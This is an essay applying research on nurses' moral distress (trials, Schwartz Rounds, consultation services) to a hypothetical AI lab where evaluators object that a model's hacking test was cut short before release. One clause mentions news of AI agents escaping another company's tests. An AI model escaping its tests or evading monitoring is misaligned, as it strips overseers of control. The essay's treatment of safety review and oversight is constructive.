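| Programme | People in the programme and the control group | Effect on moral distress | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two six-hour workshops, Iran | 30 and 30 | Lower | 4 weeks afterwards |
| Two four-hour workshops, Iran | 30 and 30 | Lower | 2 months afterwards |
| Weekly writing about distressing situations, Iran | 55 and 51 | No significant change | At the end of the 8-week programme |
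| Monthly ethics discussions, Sweden | 31 and 27 | No significant difference | 6 months after the start |

Across all designs, 21 studies measured moral distress directly and well enough to show the direction of any change. Eight found a clear reduction, eight found no significant change, four had mixed results and one found an increase. Twelve of the 21 had no comparison group, including five of the eight that found a clear reduction.

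A comparison group matters because high scores tend to fall on their own. Suppose people's scores on two surveys correlate at 0.7. People who score 20 points above average on the first survey will average about 14 points above it on the second, even if the lab does nothing. A lab that acts only on high scores will therefore see this kind of improvement after almost any response, even an ineffective one.

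The Swedish trial is the best test of regular ethics discussions. Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025), in *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, randomly assigned five hospital wards to discuss a real case for an hour each month and four wards to carry on as usual. After six months, the average MMD-HP score had fallen from 72 to 67 on the discussion wards and risen from 65 to 66 on the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Distress about patient-level problems was lower on the discussion wards at three months, but not at six. Staff on those wards rated their ethical climate better, though they had started slightly ahead. Only 58 people completed all three surveys, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

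*Evaluation of Interventions to Address Moral Distress* (Wocial, Miller and colleagues, 2023) tested ethics discussions in four American hospital units. The units alternated between three weeks with discussions and three weeks without, with two units starting each way. The differences favoured the discussions by 1.6 and 1.1 points on the Moral Distress Thermometer, but with only 31 people neither was statistically significant. In interviews, 18 of 20 participants said the discussions had lowered their distress. The researchers also posted each unit's scores on the wall every week, but this alone had no significant effect on distress.

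**Schwartz Rounds** are hospital meetings, usually monthly, where a panel describes the emotional side of a case or theme and the audience joins in. The Mid Staffordshire inquiry's 2013 report pointed to them as a way to improve staff wellbeing and care, according to *Effectiveness of a group intervention to reduce the psychological distress* (Dawson, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021). That study compared 51 regular attenders with 233 people who never went, at ten British healthcare organisations. Over eight months, the share with poor psychological health fell from 25% to 12% among attenders and from 37% to 34% among the others.

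The improvement among attenders amounts to about seven people. They had also chosen to attend and were healthier from the start, so the Rounds may not explain all of it. The questionnaire measured general psychological distress, not moral distress. Schwartz Rounds also exclude problem-solving and action plans by design. They might have comforted the emergency nurses at Mid Staffordshire, but the department would still have been short of nurses.

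Cynda Rushton's programme at two American hospitals gave nurses 24 hours of training in mindfulness, ethics and communication, including a simulation with actors. Morley and colleagues report that moral distress did not change among the 192 nurses who took part, compared with 223 who did not, although the trained nurses became more resilient and more confident about ethical problems. According to *What is the State of Organisational Compassion‐Based Interventions*, their engagement with work also rose, from 4.97 to 5.28, but their intention to leave did not fall significantly. The training seems to have done what resilience training should do, but there was little reason for the nurses' distress to disappear if it came from obstacles on their wards.

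Little is known about how long any benefit lasts. Neither of the randomised trials that found a reduction followed nurses for more than two months. One study included by Morley and colleagues found slightly lower distress at an American children's service 20 months after it introduced specialist consultations and debriefings. But the researchers did not match each person's answers from before and after the programme, and the number of respondents fell from 413 to 364, so some of the most distressed staff may have left.

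### How does a moral distress consultation work?

A moral distress consultation is the hospital response most useful to a lab, because its purpose is to find out what is stopping people from acting. Amos, Whitehead and Epstein (2024), in *Moral Distress Consultation Services*, describe the procedure at two American hospitals. Here it is applied to an invented ward that keeps giving drugs to confused patients because nobody is free to sit with them:

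1. **Request.** A nurse pages the service, as any healthcare worker can at any hour.
2. **Meeting.** The service arranges a one-hour meeting at a time when people from several professions can come. One consultant leads and another takes notes, but neither writes anything in a patient's chart.
3. **Causes.** The consultants explain what moral distress is and ask what is causing it. The nurses begin with last night's patient, then realise that the same thing has happened four times this month.
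4. **Obstacles.** The group works out what prevents the nurses from doing what they think is right. Only a day manager can book a sitter, and most patients become confused at night.
5. **Strategies.** The group suggests letting the senior night nurse book sitters and identifies the director who could approve this.
6. **Summary.** The nurse who made the request receives a summary, and the consultants offer to follow up.

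The meeting about one patient led to a booking rule. The University of Virginia's *What is moral distress?* lists this kind of wider change as a goal of its consultations, which are meant to address problems that keep harming care, such as poor communication and ineffective protocols.

Ann Hamric and Elizabeth Epstein evaluated a moral distress consultation service in 2017, using data from 59 people who had requested consultations over ten years. In interviews three months after a consultation, 83% said it had led to a solution to a key problem, a change in how staff behaved or a better process, Morley and colleagues report. Scores on the Moral Distress Thermometer fell from 3.46 before consultations to 2.79 afterwards, according to Wocial and colleagues. The evaluation had no comparison group, and people who request a consultation may be inclined to think it worked. *Effect of a Moral Distress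 Consultation Service on Moral Distress*, a later evaluation by Epstein, Shah and Marshall (2021), found an effect on distress that Brännström and colleagues describe as marginal.

For safety, the 83% figure is more interesting than the small fall in distress because it concerns changes at work. It would be much stronger evidence if someone had checked those changes, but Amos and colleagues say neither hospital tracks whether anyone carries out the strategies from a consultation. On the invented ward, for example, the director might never see the proposal about sitters.

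Consultations also identify causes of distress, such as the 209 that fed into the MMD-HP. A lab could use its own consultation notes in the same way. If five of its first eight consultations involved a release date that the company announced before testing began, the lab would have found a problem that an average score could not show, and it could add a question about that problem to the next survey.

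The two hospitals had completed 256 consultations by June 2023, or roughly ten a year each, although both have more than 650 beds. Staff turnover is one reason for the low number, since new employees don't know the service exists. A lab that waited for requests would probably hear from few people, so it should also offer a consultation whenever a team's distress rises.

### A worked example at an AI lab

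Suppose a lab's evaluation team has nine members. Usually one of them scores 4 or more on the monthly distress question, but in March five do. The lab is due to release its new model in three weeks.

The outside organisation that runs the survey sends an interviewer who does not report to anyone responsible for the release. Within five working days, she speaks to all nine people so that their manager can't tell who had the high scores. This precaution is worth the extra time. When Wocial and colleagues posted scores on hospital units, one "severe" rating made staff want to know whose it was, and a participant said that person might not give that answer again.

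The interviewer asks each person what they think should happen, what is stopping it, and which record would show whether they are right. Two of the five people are mainly exhausted. One is frightened by news of AI agents escaping from another company's tests. The other two say that managers cut the hacking test from four weeks to six days and did not answer their objection.

The interviewer sorts what she has heard by cause, and the lab deals with each cause separately:

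| Cause | Action | Deadline | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | The head of evaluation postpones other projects or adds staff, and has someone recheck work done during the longest shifts | 10 working days | Tells the team which work will stop and when their hours will fall |
| General fear of AI | The lab offers counselling and a briefing on its own safeguards, where staff can name any safeguard they think is missing | 5 working days | Answers the questions from the briefing, including those the lab can't yet resolve |
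| Blocked safety concern | A reviewer outside the release team compares the test plan with the test records and recommends whether to extend the test | 3 working days, and before release | Tells the team and the board's safety committee what the lab decided, who decided it and why |

The reviewer finds that the plan allowed 28 days and that the team never tested attacks lasting longer than a day. She recommends two more weeks. The executive in charge agrees to ten days, because the team can test long attacks in that time and postpone some less urgent checks. The two evaluators still think this is too short, but they know who gave the reason for it and can argue with that reason.

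The three causes can overlap. Someone who is afraid of AI may reveal in the briefing that the lab has no way to shut down its agents quickly, which is a safety concern and should go to the reviewer. The interviewer should not disregard what people say because she has labelled them "burnt out" or "anxious". If she can't decide between workload and a blocked safety concern, she should send the case to the reviewer, because an unnecessary look at the test records takes only a few hours.

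The lab should record each action separately for the same reason. An Iranian programme described in *An educational program of reducing moral distress (PRMD) in nurses* combined training with lighter workloads, changes in how managers divided duties, and relaxing music on the wards. If distress falls after a package like that, nobody can tell whether the lighter workloads or the music caused the drop. At the AI lab, the interviewer would go back after the next release and ask how long the test took, whether the hours had fallen and whether staff had received their answers.

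### Would this give the most anxious people a veto?

An executive might object that this procedure gives the most anxious staff undue influence. People differ in how easily they become distressed, and an evaluator whose distress can hold up a release may be no better at judging risk than her calmer colleague. Staff would also learn that reporting a distress score of 9 gets more attention than reporting a 3.

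In this procedure a high score only starts an inquiry, and the result depends on what the reviewer finds. These problems would be serious if the score itself decided the result. Hospital consultations have the same limit. Mr Jones, the nursing home resident, kicked and punched his nurses, and they wanted him given a sedative. They could not have used a consultation to overrule his wife, but they might have used one to get his doctors to see him for longer than a few minutes.

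But an inquiry can become a veto if it lasts long enough. Even a three-day inquiry would delay a release due tomorrow, and a team that raised the same concern every month could cause several delays. The lab should therefore set a time limit and refuse to reopen a concern without new evidence. It could also let an executive release a model before the inquiry ends, provided the executive records the concern and the reason for going ahead and sends both to the board's safety committee. A lab might reasonably forbid this for models that could help people cause mass harm, regardless of how distressed staff are.

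Inquiries also take time. In the earlier example, the survey flagged ten of a lab's 40 teams. If each inquiry took two working days, ten would take 20 days, or about a third of one person's time over a quarter. That is little staff time for a company that trains frontier models, even if most inquiries find nothing unsafe.

The executive is right that calm people deserve the same hearing as distressed ones. A lab can let anyone request an inquiry, whatever their distress score, just as any healthcare worker can page the consultation service. Authority to stop work should likewise depend on a person's job, not their distress. The engineer watching a hacking test should be able to shut it down if the monitoring fails.

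Managers can make the opposite mistake and dismiss distressed staff as difficult. Amos and colleagues quote one consultant who wished hospital leaders would stop seeing people who took part in consultations as "whiners or complainers", since those people were taking a risk by speaking up. An inquiry protects against this mistake too, because a manager who thinks an evaluator is overreacting has to let someone else look at the test records.

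Sometimes the manager will be right. The reviewer might find that new software completes the checks in six days, when they used to take four weeks. The lab should then explain this to the evaluator in writing, show her the results and release the model on time. If she is still distressed, the lab can offer her counselling without changing its decision.
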